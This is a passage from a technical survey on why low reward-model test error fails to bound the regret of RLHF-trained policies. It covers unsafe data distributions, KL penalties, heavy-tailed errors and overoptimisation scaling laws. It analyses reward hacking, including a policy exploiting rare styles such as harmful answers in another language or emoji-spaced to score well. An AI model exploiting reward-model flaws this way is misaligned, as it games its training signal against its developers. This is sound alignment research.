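Even if a reward model's test error were low enough, engineers would have to confirm this, and they can only estimate the error from a finite sample. A test set can miss rare responses, just as a training set can. In the three-response example, even a test set of 3,000 responses has a 5% chance of containing no bad ones.

Reward models are usually designed without a limit on how high they can score a response, and without such a limit no finite sample can give a guaranteed upper bound on the average error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues explain why in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). An outcome with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the average however small τ is, and a sample that doesn't contain the outcome gives no information about v. If R̂ is wrong by 100,000 times the range of R on one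 response in a million, this adds 0.1 to the test error, but a test set of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a related result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, for quantities that can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Any method whose confidence intervals for the mean are valid for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

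Budde and colleagues obtain guaranteed lower bounds on the mean of quantities that are never negative, such as absolute errors, and these bounds approach the true mean as the sample grows. A test set can therefore prove that a reward model is bad, but proving that one is good requires a known upper limit on the error.

If engineers know the range of R, they can bound the error by clipping R̂ to that range. Clipping never increases an error, and it keeps the error, as a fraction of the range, between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. At 95% confidence, determining the test error to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 examples, and determining it to within 0.0001 takes 184 million. If R̂ makes no error on n examples, the test error is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is a better estimate. Establishing an ε of 0.0001 then takes 30,000 examples with no error. The thresholds in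 the table would take 1.5 million for one-token responses, 75 billion for two tokens and more than 10^471 for 100 tokens.

These figures assume that annotators can report the true reward exactly. Comparisons between responses contain much less information than exact rewards, so verifying the same threshold from comparisons would take more data. Clipping doesn't make the threshold less strict. In the three-response example, a clipped R̂ can still score the bad response 1, which ties it with the good response at a test error of 0.001.

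Extrapolation can extend a test's results, but not nearly far enough to guarantee low regret. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces some undesirable behaviour. It finds that the largest probability observed grows predictably with the number of queries, and uses this to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. This is useful for a finished model that is about to receive many more queries, but of little use for a policy that training is pushing towards whatever R̂ overrates. A factor of a thousand is also small beside 10^470.

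Reducing the error has limited prospects, so the other option is to change the data distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret, including the KL penalty, using the error of a recalibrated reward and a coverage factor that depends on the distribution of labelled examples. If the rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The error also falls as labels accumulate, so the paper focuses on choosing a distribution that makes the coverage factor small.

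## Which training distributions allow high regret at a fixed test error?

Theorem 3.1 shows that, for a given training distribution D, a small enough test error makes D safe. But engineers usually cannot push the test error much below a certain level, say 1%, though they have some choice over which prompts and responses to label. For a fixed test error ε and acceptable regret L, only some choices of D are safe.

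### A bad policy that the data hardly cover

D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D assigns a total probability of less than ε to the state-action pairs that the policy ever visits (Fluri and colleagues, Proposition 3.3).

The proof constructs a reward model R̂ that has low test error and makes the bad policy optimal. At every pair in the policy's support, R̂ equals the highest value that R takes anywhere. At all other pairs, it equals R.

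1. Outside the support, R̂ has no error. Inside, it overrates each pair by at most the range of R, which counts as an error of at most 1. Since D gives the support a probability below ε, the test error is also below ε.
2. R̂ never exceeds max R, so no policy can have a proxy return above max R/(1 − γ). The bad policy never leaves its support, so it earns max R at every step and reaches this ceiling. It is therefore optimal for R̂.

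Other policies may tie with the bad one, and the definition counts a tie as a failure because it requires every optimal policy to have low regret. But the result doesn't depend on ties. D assigns the support a probability strictly less than ε, so R̂ could be slightly higher than max R there and still pass the test. If the bad policy is deterministic, every optimal policy for this new R̂ does exactly what the bad policy does.

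In the three-response example, the policy that always gives the bad response has regret 1, and its support has probability 0.001 under D. The proposition therefore implies that D is unsafe for every ε above 0.001, which agrees with the exact threshold.

More data about good behaviour doesn't help. A safe D has to put a weight of at least ε on the support of every policy whose regret is L or more, so annotators must see plenty of bad behaviour. When D comes from a reference policy, fine-tuning that policy on better examples makes bad responses rarer, which can turn a safe D into an unsafe one. D very easily fails this requirement when responses are long, because a deterministic policy gives one response per prompt, and D's weight on its support is the average probability of those responses, which is tiny.

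### When every training distribution is unsafe

Labelling more of the rare behaviour leaves less probability for other behaviour, because the probabilities in D sum to 1. By Corollary 3.4, every training distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies that each have regret of at least L and no two of which ever visit the same state-action pair.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. The supports don't overlap, so the probabilities that D gives them add up to at most 1. With N policies, the least covered support has a probability of at most 1/N, which is at most ε. Applying the construction from Proposition 3.3 to that support gives a reward model with a test error of at most ε. (The proposition asks for a probability strictly below ε, but the definition of a safe distribution allows a test error of exactly ε, so the construction also works when the two are equal.)

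For ε = 0.01, 100 such policies are enough. The most even choice of D puts 1% of its probability on each policy's support. A reward model can then be right about everything that 99 of the policies do, give the highest possible reward to everything the hundredth does, and still have a test error of at most 1%. Any less even D puts less than 1% on some policy's support, so overrating that policy adds even less to the test error.

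This is consistent with Theorem 3.1. The even distribution over 100 supports may well be safe at a test error below 1%. Making every training distribution D unsafe at ε = 0.0001 would take 10,000 policies.

It is easy to find many disjoint bad policies for a language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models, with vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, to score every possible one-token answer to a question. If half of the smaller vocabulary consists of bad answers to any given prompt, one policy can give the first bad token for each prompt, another the second, and so on. This makes 64,000 policies with disjoint supports, so every D is unsafe at any ε of about 0.000016 or more, even when responses are one token long.

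### Harmful answers in many styles

Fluri and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a chatbot that should refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. Engineers train the reward model to penalise helpful answers to these requests and to reward refusals. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, for example in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, so at least one style will be very rare in the data. R̂ can give harmful answers in that style a high score with almost no increase in test error, and the policy may then learn to produce them. They argue that the corollary's conditions are easy to meet when there is one policy per style.

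*M-RewardBench* (2024), a multilingual benchmark for reward models, includes 23 languages besides English. Combining these with five ways of formatting the text would give 115 styles, enough for a test error of 1%. The policies' supports are disjoint as long as each policy keeps to its own style on every prompt, including harmless ones. If two policies gave the same soup recipe, their supports would overlap. A real language model gives every string some probability, so its support includes every string. But it can come arbitrarily close to using only one style, and its regret then comes arbitrarily close to that of a policy that uses only that style.

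It is less obvious that each policy has high regret. Suppose that 1% of prompts are dangerous and that a policy gives the worst possible answer to these and the best possible answer to all others. If the gap between the best and worst answers is the same size for every prompt, the regret is only 0.01. If the gap is 100 times larger for dangerous prompts, the regret is

(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.50

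So the example depends on how heavily R weighs harm. A designer who cares about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) would probably give harm a large weight. They could also define the problem over dangerous prompts alone, where a policy that always answers harmfully has a regret near 1. A policy that always answers harmless prompts in an odd style loses reward too, since most people who ask for a recipe in English don't want it in another language or full of emoji. The conditions therefore plausibly hold for a chatbot at a test error of 1%, though not for every R.

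### The exact set of safe distributions

Proposition 3.3 and its corollary identify some unsafe distributions but may miss others. For training without a penalty, Theorem 3.5 identifies all of them. For a given problem and a given L, there is a matrix M such that, for every ε above 0, D is safe if and only if

M · D > ε · range R in every row

where D is written as a column of probabilities. Each row is one linear inequality.

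The inequalities are linear because the test error of a fixed R̂ is the sum of its errors weighted by the probabilities in D. D is safe when every R̂ that makes a high-regret policy optimal has a test error above ε. Infinitely many reward models make such a policy optimal, but we only need to check a finite number of them, the ones that could do so with the smallest test error.

In the three-response example, the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so always giving the ordinary response has a regret of 0.5. With L = 0.5, a reward model causes a failure if the ordinary or the bad response has the highest score or ties for it. Three changes to R can achieve this most cheaply:

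| Change to R | Added test error | D must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the bad response from 0 to 1 | D(bad) | D(bad) > ε |
| Raise the ordinary response from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 × D(ordinary) | D(ordinary) > 2ε |
| Lower the good response from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 × D(good) | D(good) > 2ε |

Combining changes adds no further restrictions. For example, R̂ could raise the bad response to 0.5 and lower the good one to 0.5, for a test error of (D(bad) + D(good))/2. If D satisfies the three inequalities, this error is more than 1.5ε. So D is safe if and only if it gives the bad response more than ε and each of the other two more than 2ε.

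The original D, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001, fails the first inequality at ε = 0.01. Moving 0.01 of probability from the ordinary response to the bad one would make D safe. The third inequality covers a failure that Proposition 3.3 leaves out, where R̂ underrates good behaviour instead of overrating bad behaviour. The three minimum probabilities add up to 5ε, so no D is safe once ε reaches 0.2.

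The safe distributions form a convex set with flat sides, so any mixture of two safe distributions is also safe. With three responses, all distributions form a triangle, and the safe ones form a smaller triangle inside it with (1 − 5ε)² of the area, or about 90% at ε = 0.01.

The safe share shrinks quickly as the number of responses grows. If one good response has reward 1 and n − 1 bad ones have reward 0, then by the same reasoning D is safe if and only if every response has a probability above ε. The safe distributions make up a share (1 − nε)^(n−1) of all distributions, as long as nε is below 1. The table gives this share for ε = 0.01.

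| Number of responses | Share of distributions that are safe |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 2 × 10^−15 |
| 100 | 0 |

These shares are not the probabilities that a real dataset is safe, because training distributions aren't chosen at random. But with 50 responses, a designer would have to spread the data quite evenly across them to get a safe D, and the probabilities a fluent language model assigns to responses are very uneven.

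Fluri and colleagues derive formulas for M and an algorithm to compute it, which they use on toy environments. They consider the computation infeasible in realistic problems because M depends on the true reward R, the transition rule and the set of deterministic policies with regret of at least L. The transitions are simple for a language model that gives a single response, but R is still unknown, and engineers who knew R would not need a reward model. The number of policies can also be an obstacle, since even 100 states and 4 actions give 4^100, or about 10^60, deterministic policies.

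### Reward models trained on preferences

The proofs use mean absolute error, while RLHF fits R̂ to comparisons. The negative results still apply because mean absolute error gives an upper bound on many common training losses. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so changing the scores of two responses by e₁ and e₂ changes the predicted preference between them by at most (e₁ + e₂)/4. If both responses come from D, the average change is at most half the mean absolute error. The log loss has a slope of at most 1 in the score difference, so its average rises by at most twice the mean absolute error.

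For the original three-response model, which had a mean absolute error of 0.00101, the predicted preferences change by at most 0.0005 on average and the loss rises by at most about 0.002. A reward model constructed as in Proposition 3.3 would also do almost as well as R on held-out comparisons.

This argument doesn't extend to the positive results, because a low preference loss doesn't guarantee the small mean absolute error that Theorem 3.1 relies on.

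### Would training produce such a reward model?

The main objection to these results is that the proofs choose R̂ by hand. The chosen R̂ is correct almost everywhere and assigns the maximum reward to exactly the behaviour of one bad policy. A neural network computes scores from features that many responses share, so training it to score bomb instructions low in English may also lower their score in Swahili. If training never produces the worst-case R̂, a distribution can meet the definition of unsafe without leading to high regret in practice.

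Suppose that the reward model's score is c, plus a if the answer is harmful, plus b if it is in Swahili. Harmless English answers determine c, harmful English answers determine a, and harmless Swahili answers determine b. The score of a harmful Swahili answer must then be a + b + c, even though D gives such answers no probability. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses this idea to prove that if the data approximately cover the space of features, even without covering every response, the bound on the generalisation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But the paper also notes that strict feature coverage often fails in practice. In the example, a network with an extra feature for "harmful and in Swahili" could give those answers any score without changing its error on the data.

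Experiments across languages support the objection. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons or on machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. On translated benchmarks, the English-trained models did better on average in all four languages than the models trained on the language of the test, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. One English-trained model ranked 71.6% of the Korean pairs correctly without any Korean preference data, whereas the worst-case R̂ could have ranked them all wrongly. Hong and colleagues attribute the transfer to the underlying language models, which had already learned from text in many languages.

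The transfer is far from complete. On Chinese chat prompts, the same English-trained model was right only 54.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM, a widely used open reward model, fell from 90.4% in English to 69.6% in Chinese. *M-RewardBench* found an average drop of more than 8% from English to other languages for reward models that output a score directly, and 3% for those that generate a written judgement. *reWordBench* (2025) found that reward models also get worse when their input is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. Replacing spaces with emoji is a change of this kind. These results are all averages over test pairs, but a policy could exploit a single style in which harmful answers score well.

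Trained reward models do make the kind of errors that the theorems require. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searched for poor and unusual responses that leading reward models score highly, and succeeded in over 80% of attempts. The targets included a 340-billion-parameter model, and the responses included text with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. This shows that training produces serious overestimates, but not that any of these responses had the highest possible score, which the construction in Proposition 3.3 requires.

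Finding responses that the reward model overrates also took a deliberate search. Bukharin and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. They counted a success when a response scored above average on the target reward model but far below average on the stronger one. Their search succeeded on all the test prompts, while ordinary policy training succeeded on 1.3%, even when continued for three times as many steps as gave the best results. After two rounds of retraining the target model on the responses the search found, the search no longer worked, and policy training could run for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking (a rising score with worsening behaviour).

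*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection only in part. It assumes that the true reward R depends on a single hidden direction in the input and studies how a two-layer network finds it. This setting is much more favourable than the worst case, because R has a simple structure that the network can learn. The paper proves bounds on how far the policy's true reward falls short of a target policy's, but to get them it gives more weight to high-reward examples when fitting the reward model and limits how strongly the policy may concentrate on high scores. It notes that a small error under the reference policy doesn't by itself control the policy's value, because optimisation can amplify mild errors where rewards are high.

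Fluri and colleagues concede that deep learning often avoids the worst case, but argue that systems capable of real harm need some minimal guarantee. They call their results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. They think the most promising subject for future work is the biases of particular learning algorithms.

They also say that these biases do not appear to prevent the problem in standard RLHF, and cite their theorem for preference learning with a KL penalty. That theorem accounts for the loss and the penalty, but it allows any reward model that passes the test, so it doesn't resolve the objection about how neural networks generalise. However, the objection doesn't provide a guarantee until someone shows that the relevant features are covered.

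The optimiser may also fail to find the flaw. The definition of a safe distribution assumes a policy that is optimal for R̂, and real training stops well before that. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a paper that cites Fluri and colleagues on reward hacking, study policy gradient, the usual method for training language models on a reward. They compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that differs from it only on a set Z of outputs. The two policies stay within a total variation distance δ of each other up to time T if the initial policy gives Z a probability of at most

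2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest difference between the two rewards on Z, B is the largest norm of any output's feature vector, and time is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. The result holds because an output's direct effect on the policy update is proportional to its current probability, so a rare output has little influence however wrong its score is.

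The protection weakens quickly as training goes on. With δ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit on the probability of Z is 4.5 × 10^−7 at T = 1 and 2.1 × 10^−11 at T = 2. A single 100-token string with probability 10^−470 would stay under the limit until T is above 100, but a style of answer that makes up one response in ten thousand would exceed it before T = 1. The theorem also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

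If policy gradient starts from D in the three-response example, with a separate parameter for each response, the parameter for the good response at first grows about 98 times as fast as the one for the bad response. This is because the good response is 100 times as likely and scores almost as high. The policy therefore shifts to the good response first and takes far longer to shift to the bad one, which an ideal optimiser would choose because it scores 0.01 higher. An engineer who stopped training in between would have a policy with a regret near 0, even though the reward model's optimal policy has a regret of 1. Best-of-n sampling has no such delay, and in the same example it had already lost much of its true reward by n = 1,000.

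## Does a penalty for leaving the reference policy prevent the mismatch?

Most of the results so far concern training without a penalty. With RLHF's KL penalty, the optimal policy, or penalised optimum, has the closed form given earlier:

π̂(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(R̂(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a | s) · exp(R̂(s, a)/λ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising a response's score by λ multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.7.

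In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy is D, λ = 0.1, and R̂ scores the bad response 1.01. The penalised optimum then gives the good response 93.3% of the time, the ordinary one 5.7% and the bad one 1.0%. Its regret is 0.04, compared with 1 for the unpenalised optimum. The penalty works well here because the bad response scores only 0.01 more than the good one, which is far too little to make up for being a hundred times rarer in the reference policy.

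But R̂ could score the bad response higher. If the score is 1.69, the new policy gives the bad response 90% of the probability and has a regret of 0.91, twice the reference policy's 0.45. The test error is still only 0.0017. The new policy's KL divergence is 6.1, so the penalty is 0.61, which is less than the 1.07 it gains in proxy return over the reference policy.

A larger λ makes such a failure harder to produce. It also reduces what the policy can gain from a perfect reward model:

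| λ | Regret if R̂ = R | Score at which the bad response gets 90% | Test error this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.69 | 0.0017 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 3.34 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 9.67 | 0.0097 |

At λ = 1, the test error must be about nine times as large as at λ = 0.01 for the failure to occur, but the policy hardly improves on the reference policy even when R̂ is exactly right.

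### Guarantees and impossibility results with a penalty

Theorem 4.1 of Fluri and colleagues is the counterpart of Theorem 3.1 for penalised training. It assumes that D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, that the penalty is smallest at the reference policy, and that the reference policy is not already the penalised optimum for R. Under these assumptions, there is some ε above 0 such that if the reward model's expected error on D is at most ε, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy.

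As ε shrinks, R̂ approaches R at every pair, so the trained policy approaches a penalised optimum for R. That optimum has a higher return minus penalty than the reference policy, and its penalty is at least as large, so its return is also higher. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement on the reference policy, whereas Theorem 3.1 guaranteed regret below any chosen limit. The penalty itself causes some regret, as the second column of the table shows, and reducing the test error does not remove it.

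The required ε can still be impractically small. In the three-response example with λ = 0.1, a test error of about 0.0014 is enough to make the trained policy no better than the reference policy, compared with 0.001 without a penalty.

Theorem 4.2 is the negative counterpart. Take a deterministic policy with regret 1, the worst possible. D is unsafe if the total probability it gives to the pairs that this policy visits is at most

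ε / (1 + C)

The constant C is finite and depends on the decision process, the worst policy, L, λ and the penalty. Proposition 3.3, which covers training without a penalty, required a probability below ε. The penalty makes the condition stricter because R̂ must now overrate the bad policy by enough to outweigh the penalty, and a larger overestimate adds more to the test error. Likewise, in the three-response example, the bad response needed a score of 1.69 rather than 1.

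In RLHF, the reference policy usually generates the training data as well, so a response that is rare in D is also expensive under the KL penalty. Theorem 6.1 covers this case. Suppose that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and that every prompt has at least one response that is bad and sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy. "Bad" means that its true reward is below

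(1 − L) · (highest reward for the prompt) + L · (lowest reward for the prompt)

Then the distribution of prompts and reference responses is unsafe for RLHF with a KL penalty, whatever the distribution of prompts.

The closed form shows why making the bad response rarer doesn't help. If its probability is p, its score must rise by λ · log(1/p) to make up for its rarity. Its contribution to the test error is p times the amount by which R̂ overrates it. Since the required score grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, this contribution shrinks towards zero as p does. With λ = 0.1 and the other two responses nearly unchanged, a bad response with probability one in a million needs a score of 2.4 to get more than 90% of the policy's probability, at a test error of 0.0000024. For a string with probability 10^−470, the required score is 109 and the test error is about 10^−468.

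The failure requires even less test error when the error is measured on preferences. Two responses drawn from the reference policy include the bad one with probability at most 2p, and raising its score under R̂ doesn't change the predicted preferences on any other pair.

Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet these conditions, because nearly all possible responses are extremely unlikely.

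Limiting the range of R̂ blocks this construction. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/λ), which is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1, so a string with probability 10^−470 stays negligible. But an overrated response can still become the most likely one if it is more common than the good responses under the reference policy. For example, the reference policy might give the good response with probability 0.001, the ordinary one with 0.989 and the bad one with 0.01, while R̂ scores the bad response 1, the same as the good one. The test error is then 0.01, but the penalised optimum gives the bad response 57% of the time and the good one 6%. Its regret is 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy.

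### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Scores of 2.4 or 109 for a worthless response seem extreme when R lies between 0 and 1, so whether a KL penalty works in practice depends on how often a reward model makes large errors. The calculation above gives a rough threshold. An overestimate of size z can outweigh the penalty unless its probability is much below exp(−z/λ).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study this question in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by treating the error as a random variable. As before, X is the true reward of a response drawn from the reference policy, Z is the error and X̂ = X + Z is the proxy reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t, as it does for power laws and log-normal distributions. Other distributions, including the Gaussian and exponential, are light-tailed.

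Their first result is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build one, choose a threshold t and raise the probability of all responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t, scaling down all other responses evenly. These responses score more than t, so the expected proxy reward rises by about c or more. If F(t) is their original probability, the KL divergence is at most about

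(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this product goes to zero as t increases. The gain stays at c, which can be as large as we like.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t^−3 for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5. A policy that raises the probability of scores above 10,000 from 10^−12 to 0.001 gains about 15 in expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the new probability to 0.00001 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the first policy can change its average by at most 0.001 and the second by at most 0.00001.

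The construction fails for light tails. If F(t) = exp(−t), the KL divergence is about (c/t) · t = c, which doesn't go to zero. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a divergence of d allows the mean to rise by at most √(2d), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of 0.2. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that a bounded KL divergence limits how far the mean of a light-tailed quantity can rise, and that this limit goes to zero with the divergence.

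Together, the two results imply an outcome called catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero. Their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. It applies to language models because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every reweighting of complete responses corresponds to some policy.

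The result shows that such policies exist, but training might find other policies instead. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could allow true reward to rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, because once proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than maintaining the quality of ordinary answers does. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe but may have a drawback. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

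If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the penalty does its job. The closed form gives a short derivation. The weight of a response is exp(X̂/λ) = exp(X/λ) · exp(Z/λ). Since X and Z are independent under the reference policy, multiplying by one factor for each leaves them independent, and the new distribution of X is the same as if the policy had trained on the true reward with the same λ. (The tails must fall faster than every exponential for Z(s) to be finite at every λ, as Gaussian tails do.)

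In the earlier noise example, the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the expected true reward rises by 1/0.5 = 2 and the expected error by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the proxy rises by 2.5, and 80% of that gain is true reward. The true reward keeps rising as λ decreases, and Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit if it has no upper limit.

### The tails of real reward models

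Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

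Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so a KL penalty would keep a policy from exploiting errors like this one.

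Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling, treats scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal and finds that the troublesome outliers are low scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from a Skywork reward model on competition mathematics. In nine further examples, the full distribution was skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20%.

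*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so a test of pairwise accuracy can't detect it. But in training with a KL penalty, it made the relationship between the proxy reward and a stronger reward model's scores unstable. A Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily, gave steadier results.

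*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports Hill estimates for 500 prompts that range from light to heavy tails. This is compatible with the finding in *Catastrophic Goodhart* because the two papers use "heavy tail" differently. *Best-of-Tails* rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. A reward bounded in this way can't have a heavy tail in the sense of *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

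This evidence is weaker than the number of agreeing studies suggests. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, nor checked whether their estimates were stable as the threshold changed. A sample of 30,000 is also too small to reveal much about responses with a probability of one in a billion, which optimisation could make common. All these studies measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, but they don't show whether the errors are independent of the true reward.

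### Errors that depend on the true reward

The encouraging result of Kwa and colleagues differs from Theorem 6.1 because it assumes that a reward model's error is independent of the true reward. For Theorem 6.1, Fluri and colleagues ask whether any reward model that passes the test leads to high regret, and they are free to choose one that overrates a single bad response and is right about everything else. That model's error depends entirely on the true reward, so the independence assumption excludes it. Both results can therefore be true, and neither establishes how a trained reward model behaves.

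The error doesn't have to be extreme or biased for dependence to cause harm. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then come from responses with a true reward of at most 1, and stronger selection can't get beyond that. (They give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. In either case the unlimited improvement is gone.)

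A similar problem arises when answers are simply correct or incorrect. Suppose that R̂ gives correct answers normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Averaging exp(R̂/λ) over each group shows that the penalised optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)/λ + (σ_c² − σ_w²)/(2λ²)]

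The difference in means dominates when λ is large, and the difference in variances dominates when λ is small. If μ_c − μ_w = 1, σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.2, correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers vary slightly more. The odds of a correct answer are then highest at λ = 0.44, where they are 3.1 times those of the reference policy. At λ = 0.22 they are the same as the reference policy's, and at λ = 0.1 the policy is almost always wrong. A KL penalty can prevent this failure, but only if engineers choose λ well. The right value depends on the means and variances of both groups, which engineers can't compute without knowing which answers are correct.

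Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same reversal in best-of-n sampling. They estimate that the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This is about 270,000 with the numbers above, but only 7 if σ_w is 1.5, so a modest difference in spread can determine whether the failure appears in practice.

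*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both kinds of failure together for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded. When the error is independent, Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors have the effects already described. Laplace error, which has exponential tails, makes the true reward level off above the reference policy's average. If the error is Gaussian but most variable for bad responses, the true reward can end up below that average. In the paper's simulations of this last case, one reward model that failed still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

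They also looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task whose answers a program or an answer key can check. In six, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One used a Starling 7B reward model, of the kind whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. The program this model scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. Across all 65 combinations, the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where limiting n, the number of responses to choose from, would help.

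Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, which would not cause the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed if the errors were independent. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains the discrepancy, because responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested.

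## How large is the gap in experiments?

The theorems show that a policy can have high regret even when the reward model has low test error, but they don't predict how high the regret will be with a typical reward model. Measuring it requires a true reward that researchers can compute. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, and most later studies have followed their design.

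### The first scaling laws

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from the initial policy and labelled the response that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons as a test set and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. They shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled them to have a variance of 1.

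They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. As d increased, the gold score rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves well:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
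| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. The derivative is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n peak is therefore at a distance of α/(2β), which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

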